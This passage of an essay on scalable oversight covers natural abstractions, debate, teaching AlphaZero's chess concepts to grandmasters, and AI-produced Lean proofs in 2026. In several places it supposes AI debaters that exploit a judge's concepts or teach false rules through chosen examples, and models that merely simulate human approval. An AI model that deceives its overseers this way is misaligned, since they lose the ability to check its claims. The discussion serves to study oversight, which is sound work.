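For the other half, consider an AI system that has no concept of bias and uses a record of the first 500 flips, X₁, as its variable. This meets the mediation condition, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. The person can be sure of recovering Λ′ from this record only if X₁ alone determines Λ′. The AI system might have used X₂ instead, so X₂ alone must also determine Λ′.

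Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem has error terms, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Write H(Λ′ | Λ) for the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ, and I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) for how much X₁ still reveals about X₂ to that person. Let ε_med be an upper limit on I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the error in mediation. Let ε_red be an upper limit on both H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂), the errors in redundancy. Ordinary information theory then gives the bound:

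```
H(Λ′ | Λ)  ≤  I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁)
           ≤  I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂) + H(Λ′ | X₁)
           ≤  ε_med + 2 ε_red
```

The first line splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The second line holds because X₁ can reveal something about Λ′ only by revealing something about X₂ or about whatever X₂ leaves uncertain.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely. The person's variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. Most of that uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within 0.03 of one half, where the majority is hard to predict. Mediation is exact because the batches are independent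 given the bias, so knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

### What the theorem leaves uncertain

The theorem applies only where the person and the AI system already make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. Their predictions need to match only for some part of the world, so the theorem may cover coins and temperatures. But it does not apply to events that only the AI system foresees, and people want help supervising AI systems largely because those systems can predict things that people can't.

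Some related things have no natural latent. A father's height and his son's are related, but no quantity that one can infer from either height alone explains the whole resemblance. Their shared genes explain much of it, but nobody can infer those genes from one person's height.

Even when a translation exists, nobody may be able to find it. For example, an AI system could store its record of the first 500 flips in encrypted form. The record would still mathematically determine the share of heads, but nobody without the key could work it out. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two sides would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

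In the vault, which latent is natural depends on which observations one starts from. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two stretches of video from after the thief puts up the screen. Both show the picture on the screen, and the picture explains why they look alike, so the natural latent is the picture and not the diamond. Wentworth suggested in 2022 that video from before the theft could help tell the two apart. If the real diamond has a tiny scratch and the picture doesn't, they are separate natural abstractions. This test would fail if the picture were a perfect copy. Wentworth also pointed out that an efficient predictor might never work out what happens to the diamond behind the screen, because the video does not depend on it. In that case a reporter would have no answer to translate, although someone might be able to calculate one from the predictor's general knowledge of how objects move.

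### Concepts people have and concepts people could learn

The natural abstraction hypothesis could mean that AI systems will use the concepts people already have, or, more weakly, that they will also use some concepts people lack but could learn. Wentworth favours the weaker claim, expecting that when AI systems use unfamiliar concepts, "they'll still be the kinds-of-concepts which a human is capable of using". He makes an exception for a system on "really huge hardware", which might handle abstractions that "literally can't fit in a human brain".

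He had a similar answer for human cultures with different concepts. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he accepted that a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator would have no concept of snow. He claimed only that natural abstractions are separate from one another, with none arbitrarily close to another. Two people who both have a concept of snow will therefore have the same one, even if they define the word differently. This would explain how a person can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the word could have every slightly different meaning.

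One commenter was less optimistic, arguing that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero and that people today may likewise lack concepts that would be natural to a superhuman system. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding the navigators, who found Western maps just as baffling. Both groups had the same kind of brain and dealt with the same ocean, so their tools and methods seem to have influenced which concepts they formed. The anthropologists did eventually understand the third island, however.

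If AI systems use only concepts that people already have, a debater just has to choose the right words for the judge. If people can learn the concepts but don't have them yet, the debater also has to teach them to the judge. If a concept doesn't fit in a human brain, teaching won't be enough. This is most likely with the largest systems, which people will have the most trouble supervising.

Wentworth offers a partial remedy for concepts of this size. The pattern shared by the DNA sequences of a tree species is far too long for anyone to hold in their head, but people can still name it, reason about it and measure parts of it. Similarly, a judge could follow an argument that mentions an enormous concept, as long as no step requires the judge to keep the concept's details in mind all at once.

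The mismatch may also vary by subject. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a more advanced system is unlikely to find a better way of picking out dogs than the one people use, but quite likely to invent new physics and mathematics. People have replaced their basic physical concepts several times since the ancient Greeks, but have hardly changed their concept of a dog. The essay also predicts that AI systems will coin new concepts for specialised activities, as the inventors of chess had to do with the concept of a pawn. If this is right, the judge's everyday concepts will transfer best, and difficulties will arise in the technical work that people most want AI systems to do.

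### Yudkowsky's expectation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, wrote in 2022 that an advanced AI system would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this view explains most of their disagreement. If human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI system's ontology, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable, because instructions, corrections and values would all go wrong once the system became powerful enough. He calls this picture oversimplified, since a translation would probably exist even then, but it would be very long in the system's internal language and developers would need great precision to get it right. If natural abstraction basically works, he thinks most human concepts have a faithful translation that is not especially long.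 He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically correct at about 10–20%.

Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his 2022 wording. He expected an AI system's concepts to noticeably match human ones when those concepts only serve to predict the natural world. He would not be surprised if the system had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected a worse match for concepts about possible actions, and the worst match for concepts that partly refer to the system itself.

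Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept was "easy to understand". A person who calls a proof easy is partly describing their own effort. An AI system may have no effort to describe. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, with no single category matching the human one, although Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find a mapping. He considers human values and corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, to be heavily reflective. He also suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether developers could point an AI system at a chosen goal, even with a good translation available.

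Several people replied that a system does not have to share a reflective concept to learn it. Someone who met an intelligent alien species could learn to predict what the aliens find easy to understand without finding the same things easy. Representing what people value, including the values they claim to have but don't act on, would also help a system predict them.

This makes it likely that AI systems will represent human reactions accurately, but a human simulator does that too. A model may apply "safe" or "easy to understand" as people would because it has the same concept, or because it predicts which word a person would choose. The two give different answers only where people would choose wrongly, and nobody can use those cases as a test without already knowing the right answer. Questions about electrons are therefore probably easier for a judge. The risk is greater when a debate is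 about whether a plan is safe or whether people would approve of it if they fully understood it.

### Doubts about universal concepts

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) examined Wentworth's theory in detail in *Natural Abstractions* and checked their understanding with him. The work includes Lawrence Chan's formal proof of one of the theory's main results, the Telephone Theorem. The theorem holds that when information passes through a long chain of systems, like a whispered message in the children's game, only information carried by conserved quantities gets through in the long run.

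Chan, Lang and Jenner thought it was worth asking whether different minds converge on the same concepts, but doubted that Wentworth's approach was a good way to find out. They found the mathematics imprecise. Wentworth had announced the project as a way to test the hypothesis, but almost two years later nobody had run a major test. Meanwhile, researchers who looked inside neural networks were already making progress on whether different networks learn the same features.

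The 2025 paper answers part of this criticism by stating its assumptions exactly and including error terms. But it does calculations only for the coin and discusses gases and dice informally. It does not test a trained neural network, and its theorem cannot show whether the concepts people care about are natural latents.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a more limited explanation for shared concepts, which is that minds arrive at the same ones when they have similar data, similar limits on computation and similar aims. The agreement may end when one of these changes. For example, a creature that relies on sonar would not form all the same concepts as one that relies on sight. Similarly, sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both have to swim fast, but the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid evolved a different solution to the same problem.

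An image classifier and a person will agree on nearly every ordinary photograph of an apple, but their concepts of an apple can differ once someone optimises against the classifier. A tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make the classifier label the apple a toaster, while a person sees no difference. How closely the concepts match depends on the classifier's design. Researchers got much closer agreement by training classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions. To make these classifiers label a cloud a mountain, someone had to add a dark outline and use the white as snow, which also makes it look more like a mountain to a person.

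This is a serious problem for debate, which puts this sort of pressure on concepts. A debater gains by finding cases where a word technically applies but the judge would object if they knew all the facts. One reader replied to the essay that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to nearly every mind, so minds with different senses should still share many concepts. But the same reader guessed that the human concept of "good" is not one of them.

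It is also hard to tell what an internal state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises one difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose some part of the vault's predictor becomes active whenever the camera shows a diamond. It might represent a diamond, or "a diamond or a good picture of one", and ordinary footage fits both equally well. Two models could agree on all such footage even though their internal states represent different things.

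### Evidence from comparing models

Most evidence on convergence comes from comparisons between AI models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models with different designs and training data represent the world more and more alike as they become more capable. Researchers test this by giving two models matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and comparing how each model arranges them internally. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models score higher on common measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. When they corrected for this by measuring how high the scores were for shuffled pairs, the trend towards agreement on the overall arrangement largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are close to which, though not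 on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that this correction can remove the trend because it adjusts for picking the best-matching layers of the two models. They consider overall convergence an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they process their inputs similarly but do not reason similarly. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612 on a standard similarity score, so part of the resemblance comes from shared design. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but acknowledges that researchers disagree on what the models are converging to. Nearly all of these models learned from photographs and text that people produced. The results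 are therefore good evidence that such models share many concepts with one another, weaker evidence that they share them with people, and almost no evidence about whether people could learn a concept that only a model has.

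## Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it cannot have copied its concepts from people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal states, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. The match may weaken deeper inside a network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%.

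AlphaZero also plays far better than any person, so it may have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find some of these concepts and teach them to four of the world's best players.

### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers at each layer. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in one layer, which means a weight for each number in that layer's list. The weighted sum measures how strongly a position shows the concept. They acknowledge that this misses any concept the network stores in a more complex way.

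To find the weights without human labels, they used the program's own choices. Before each move AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations and settles on one. If a concept explains that choice, the weighted sum should be higher along the chosen line of play than along a rejected one. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest weights v that meet this condition at every step:

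```
minimise    Σ |v(i)|
subject to  v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)    for every step t
```

Here z⁺(t) is the list of numbers for the position t steps into the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is the list for the rejected line. For a plan that prevents something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Weights of zero would satisfy it, so a working version needs a minimum difference between the two sides.

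Suppose a layer had only three numbers:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |

Only the middle number is higher on the chosen line at both steps, so the simplest solution puts all the weight on it. Layer 19 of AlphaZero has 16,384 numbers, so a single pair of lines would leave far too many solutions. To narrow them down, Schut and colleagues added more rejected lines, which branch off at later moves. They also started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. This favours ideas the program learned late in its training.

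### Which concepts survived

Most directions found this way are useless for teaching because they represent ideas people already have or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages.

They first tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, they collected example positions, called prototypes, in which that direction separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Student networks learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations to reach the same level through self-play.

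This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the 20% requirement, so it doesn't mean that 97.6% of what AlphaZero knows is unteachable. Many of the rejected directions may have been ideas that earlier versions of the program already used.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The filter detects ideas that show up more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human games, so a grandmaster might still know such an idea but rarely use it.

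### Four world champions and thirteen concepts

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, in three phases:

1. The player looked for the best continuation in each puzzle.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles that used the same concepts.

Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated, or described any concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

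| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. The fourth player's gain is 9 percentage points on these figures, but the paper lists it as 6, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16.

The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the likely size of the error in that average) of 0.12. But if each change is a whole number of puzzles, that average and this pattern of rises and falls give a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. The gain is probably still more than luck, but it is much less certain than the reported standard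 error implies.

The paper describes no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, so nobody knows how much the players would have improved anyway. After a dozen puzzles in which the obvious move was wrong, a player might stop choosing the obvious move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unobvious ideas all the time. That is plausible, but a control group would have been better evidence. Some grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, just as some of the pupil networks trained on random positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

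### A bishop goes to g5 and comes back

For White's ninth move in one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5, two squares further along the same diagonal. If Black attacks it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that the black pawn is on h6.

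The pawn matters five moves later. After some exchanges in the centre, Black attacks White's queen, and White lets Black take it in return for a knight and a bishop. Players usually count a queen as nine points and those two pieces as six, but White ends up with the better position because the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

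The solution to another puzzle for the same concept is a quiet queen move, which the grandmaster also missed. After seeing AlphaZero's continuation, the grandmaster explained that the queen keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4 and prepares a later push of the b-pawn. The grandmaster called that push "not natural", since it opens up the area around White's own king. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from none of four puzzles to two of four.

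As a rough description of what the two positions have in common, Schut and colleagues say that White improves the placement of its pieces and exploits small weaknesses to prepare an unusual sacrifice. They concede that it is unclear exactly what makes the examples a single concept. The grandmaster's comments explain particular moves but don't define the concept either. If the improvement is real, an expert learned to use an idea that neither the expert nor the researchers could state.

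The lines of moves gave the grandmasters reasons of a kind. A line shows what happens if Black replies in the most natural way, and a strong player can try other replies and see why they fail. Someone who doesn't play chess would learn almost nothing from it.

### Using a concept and judging a claim made with it

A debate judge has to decide who is right when one side says the bishop manoeuvre works in a new position and the other says it loses. The study did not test whether the grandmasters could do this. Its puzzles were all positions in which the concept applied, so a player who had learned when to try the idea, but not when it fails, could still have done well.

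The teaching was also honest, because AlphaZero's continuations were its best attempt at good play and the researchers had discarded concepts that did not help another network. A dishonest debater could choose examples that teach a false rule. To test for this, researchers could give some grandmasters representative examples to study and others a misleading selection. Both groups would then see pairs of similar positions, where AlphaZero's plan wins in one and loses in the other, and say which is which. A strong chess program could check their answers.

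The study provides even less evidence about lay judges. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts, and they expect that other people may need a different kind of teaching. A lay judge who counted the pieces after the queen sacrifice would wrongly conclude that White was losing. In chess, the debaters could keep playing until one of them was checkmated, which a beginner can verify, but few other subjects have such a clear ending.

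### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers a much larger natural experiment. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and programs of similar strength became available to players the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used one such program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Each move's score was 100 minus the percentage points of win probability the player lost by not choosing the program's move. Scores hardly changed for the first 66 years and then rose sharply.

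Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the change, the first move to depart from a known sequence was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

Players seem to have done more than memorise the program's moves. Shin and colleagues set aside the roughly 40% of moves that matched the program's choice and found a similar improvement in the rest. The improvement also appeared in moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, so players had little to memorise. These results suggest that players absorbed some of the reasons behind the moves, but they cannot show which concepts the players learned or whether they could explain them.

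Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, report that Go players' decisions improved only after a free program came out in early 2017, which suggests that players learned from working with the program themselves and not just from watching AlphaGo's games. They also report that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The grandmaster study had no such comparison. However, the Go players with access could spend years asking the program about any position they liked, while the grandmasters saw a few dozen puzzles.

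In chess, Bilalić and colleagues found no similar jump. They analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found steady improvement over four decades, but no significant effect of neural-network programs on the very best players, "at least, not yet". Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player. The results for the two games may differ partly because chess players had already been learning from very strong programs since the late 1990s.

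Learning from a program also doesn't make people its equals. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) gives AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185, while no human player has exceeded 3,900. A player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

### A strategy that ordinary people could learn

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, August 2026) tested 1,155 online participants without special expertise and included a control group. Participants collected points by making ten moves through a network. Avoiding losses earned at most 2,000 points. Accepting three early losses of 50 points each opened up links worth 400 each, so the best possible total was 7 × 400 − 150 = 2,650. A simple learning program found this strategy within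 five minutes, after training on 1,000 networks.

Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the participants in 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Players in later generations chose someone from the previous one, watched that player solve four networks and then solved new networks themselves. In half the groups, programs filled three of the eight places in the first generation. One of the 600 people in the groups without programs discovered the strategy. In all 15 groups with programs, people learned it from them, and in nine of those groups it lasted to the final generation. Between 30% and 50% of the people in these groups also described it in writing.

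The experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues is better evidence of learning from a machine than the chess study, but the idea is much simpler. "Accept losses early to reach bigger rewards" is one sentence of ordinary words. Like Euclid's proof, it was hard to think of but easy to follow. In pilot experiments, the researchers also tried strategies that needed long, precise sequences of moves, and participants could not learn them or pass them on. Participants could also see each demonstrator's average score, and 87% chose the highest scorer, whereas the judge in a debate about a question nobody can check has no such score.

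### New words for machine concepts

If people and machines have different concepts, people may also need new words. Chess players' discussions would be much longer without words such as "fork" and "pin". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for concepts that only machines have, and teaching machines words for human concepts. Been Kim also worked on the chess study, which avoided the need for new words by using puzzles.

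Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description might be able to replace any new word. But such descriptions are cumbersome and, unlike "house" in "houseboat", don't combine easily with other words.

They also reject the idea that the gap will close as models grow. They expect machines that become better than people at more tasks to have more concepts that people lack. This is close to the opposite of the natural abstraction hypothesis, and they expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection. They treat the difference as a premise and illustrate it with cases such as AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move shows that the program found something strong players had missed, but not that people couldn't learn it.

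Hewitt and colleagues tried their proposal on a language model by adding new words to its vocabulary and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Two of the words taught the model human concepts, one for controlling the length of answers and one for making them more varied. A third word stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, and using it in prompts helped the researchers see what kinds of answers the model rated highly.

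They acknowledge that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. A debater could give AlphaZero's bishop idea a name, and the judge could then follow a sentence such as "this position calls for the manoeuvre". But to decide whether the sentence was true, the judge would still have to learn from examples where the manoeuvre works and where it fails.

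## Machine-checked proofs by AI in 2026

People can find out whether a mathematical argument is valid without understanding it if it is written in a language that a computer can check, whereas a grandmaster needs experience to judge whether AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre works in a new position. In 2026 AI systems produced hundreds of machine-checked proofs, some of them for problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. These proofs are probably the largest body of reasoning beyond expert level that anyone has broken down completely into checkable steps.

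In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The machine-checked proof is about 17 million lines long, according to ifeng's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026).

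### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete proof in Lean:

```
theorem swap_halves (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  have hq : q := h.right
  ⟨hq, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that, for any two propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The second line takes the right half of h, which is a proof of q, and names it hq. The last line joins hq to the left half of h to make a proof of "q and p".

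This proof uses only two rules of logic. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of either half, and separate proofs of A and B together give a proof of "A and B". If the second line used h.left, Lean would reject the file, because h.left is a proof of p and that line needs a proof of q.

Mathematicians rarely write at this level of detail. They use commands that fill in routine steps, and they refer to earlier theorems by name. Lean expands all this into steps that use only basic rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, regardless of who or what found the proof.

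A Lean proof is therefore an argument tree in which the kernel has checked every step, whereas a debate judge checks only a sample. A person reading the 17 million lines at one per second would need more than six months without a break.

The kernel can itself contain mistakes. In August 2026 its developers published an account of a bug that could have let a false proof through. Running the check can also be hard for very large proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes how Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author would not vouch for anything until the code compiled, which it did on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

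### Reading the statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. A person has to decide whether that statement means what everyone thinks it means. Fermat's Last Theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. This attempt to write it in Lean is adapted from Xena:

```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
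```

The claim that no x, y and z in ℕ satisfy x³ + y³ = z³ looks right, but it is false in Lean. Lean's ℕ, the set of natural numbers, includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition, because defining a false claim is not an error. Adding the conditions x > 0 and y > 0 makes the claim true.

This mistake does little harm because nobody can prove the faulty version. Mistakes that make a claim too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the claim covered only values of n greater than 2 and less than 3, no whole number would qualify, so the claim would be trivially true and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

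OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its results, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena blog. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. The blog's author suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were finished, and has no reason to expect the remaining ones to fail. Still, a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem. A sign error has already forced the retraction of three of the papers that had no Lean code.

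Some statements are too long to read quickly. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's statement means, and according to the Xena post, its writer has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

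The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If someone had defined one of the groups on the list wrongly, the real group would probably be missing, and the theorem would be false. However, the proof only rules out lists that are missing a group. If one entry were so loosely defined that it matched every group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless.

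Lean does not check whether the name of a theorem or definition matches its content. In July 2025, Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, asked a Lean forum for feedback on a 9,250-line file whose final theorem is named "yang_mills_existence_and_mass_gap". The name refers to a Millennium Prize problem, half of which was still open in November 2026. Most likely, at least one definition in the file is weaker than its name suggests.

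Dividing a long proof among many AI agents adds another risk, "statement drift", in which the formal claims gradually move away from the ones people meant. This was one of the main problems for Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, where agents translated a published proof in quantum complexity theory into 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. People supervised the work, and all the agents followed one shared plan. The work also corrected conditions and error bounds in the published human proof.

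### The Yang–Mills proof

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a type of theory that now describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists calculate with it using approximations and simulations that work very well. But 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains that nobody had defined the theory itself from axioms and proved that the definition made sense.

The difficulty comes from quantum mechanics. A quantum particle has no definite path, as Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, point out, and a quantum field has no definite value at each point. Physicists' formulas instead average over every possible configuration of the field. There are infinitely many, and it is not obvious that the average means anything. One way to give it a meaning has three steps:

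1. Divide a box of spacetime into small cells. The field then has a finite number of variables, and each average is an ordinary, though enormous, calculation.
2. Make the cells smaller and smaller, and prove that the averages approach definite values.
3. Enlarge the box until it covers all of spacetime.

A grid with 10 points along each of the four dimensions has 10,000 points, and halving the spacing raises this to 160,000. The number of variables grows without limit as the spacing shrinks. According to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, earlier attempts had difficulty moving from the grid to continuous spacetime. OpenAI's model completed this step for "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which contains the carriers of a force but no matter. The model produced a proof in September 2026 and finished the Lean version in October. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens,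 les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that the written version is 1,147 pages long.

OpenAI took the result to David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory. Gross formed a committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe is a leading figure in the effort to make such theories mathematically rigorous.

The 4 gravitons blogger had not expected AI to solve this problem soon, because it seemed partly social. Researchers had many competing sets of assumptions, and someone would have to persuade them that one approach was adequate. The committee's work partly supported this view. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) says that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is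 the one announced". In an earlier statement, dated 3 November, Douglas and colleagues compared the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the written proof.

The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee's statement does not spell out the weakness, but a theorem of this kind could fall short because a theory of particles that never interact also satisfies the usual axioms for a quantum field theory. A proof that some theory satisfies those axioms could therefore be correct without establishing anything about Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

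| Question | Who examined it | Answer in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does every step follow from the rules? | Lean | Yes |
| Is the theory that the proof constructs Yang–Mills theory? | The committee, using its own tests | Yes |
| Does the proof credit the earlier work it rests on? | The committee | Not properly |
| Do different ways of enlarging the box lead to the same theory? | – | Open |
| Does exciting the field always take a minimum amount of energy (the "mass gap")? | – | Open |
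| Do experts understand why the proof works? | The committee, with help from OpenAI's Astra model | Only in part |

The last row matters most for oversight. The experts were confident that the result was true before they understood the argument for it, and they relied on a model from the company that produced the proof to help them study the code. This could not affect the proof's validity, since Lean had checked it. But Lean does not check Astra's explanations, so they could still give people a mistaken idea of how the proof works.

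The pure theory is only part of what OpenAI submitted. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, the physics institute where Gross works, describes a wider result covering quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks and the force between them) and possible completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. On 25 November, after criticism that it was holding material back, the committee released everything else it had, marked as unassessed. Some of it also includes Lean proofs, but nobody on the committee has yet vouched for what their statements mean.

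### What specialists have found in the proofs

Every concept in a Lean proof has an exact definition, because the kernel rejects undefined terms. This gives mathematicians an advantage over the grandmasters, who had to work out AlphaZero's ideas from examples. But the code does not include the reason for choosing a definition. Someone could check every line of Boolos's short proof without seeing why it begins with inductive sets.

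Many of the ideas are familiar ones in new combinations. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines the main tool behind each of OpenAI's October results. One result is that a fluid, pushed by a suitable force, can carry out any computation. The proof starts with the fluid's motion and defines the force as whatever the equations of fluid flow require for that motion, but it must still show that this force behaves well. The motion combines a known way of encoding a computer's steps as movement, a method for making computations reversible, and a technique for moving boxes around without changing their volume.

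The same study classes other tools as new. One of them proves the ionization conjecture, that an atom can hold only a limited number of electrons beyond its number of protons, however heavy it is. The proof uses a blurred measurement of where the electrons are and the state of the atom given one particular result. Selecting a result raises the energy by an amount that depends on the logarithm of the result's probability, not on the number of electrons. A one-in-a-million result raises it about twice as much as a one-in-a-thousand result, whether the atom has ten electrons or a hundred. If the standard approximation for the electrons failed somewhere in the atom, selecting for that failure would produce a state with less energy than known estimates allow.

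This idea is new, but a physicist can learn it from a paragraph and a few pages of detail. OpenAI's Lean code for the paper covers only companion results. Another paper, whose tool *What the Machine Invented* classes as a new device, has no Lean code. So some of the most original ideas are among the less thoroughly checked.

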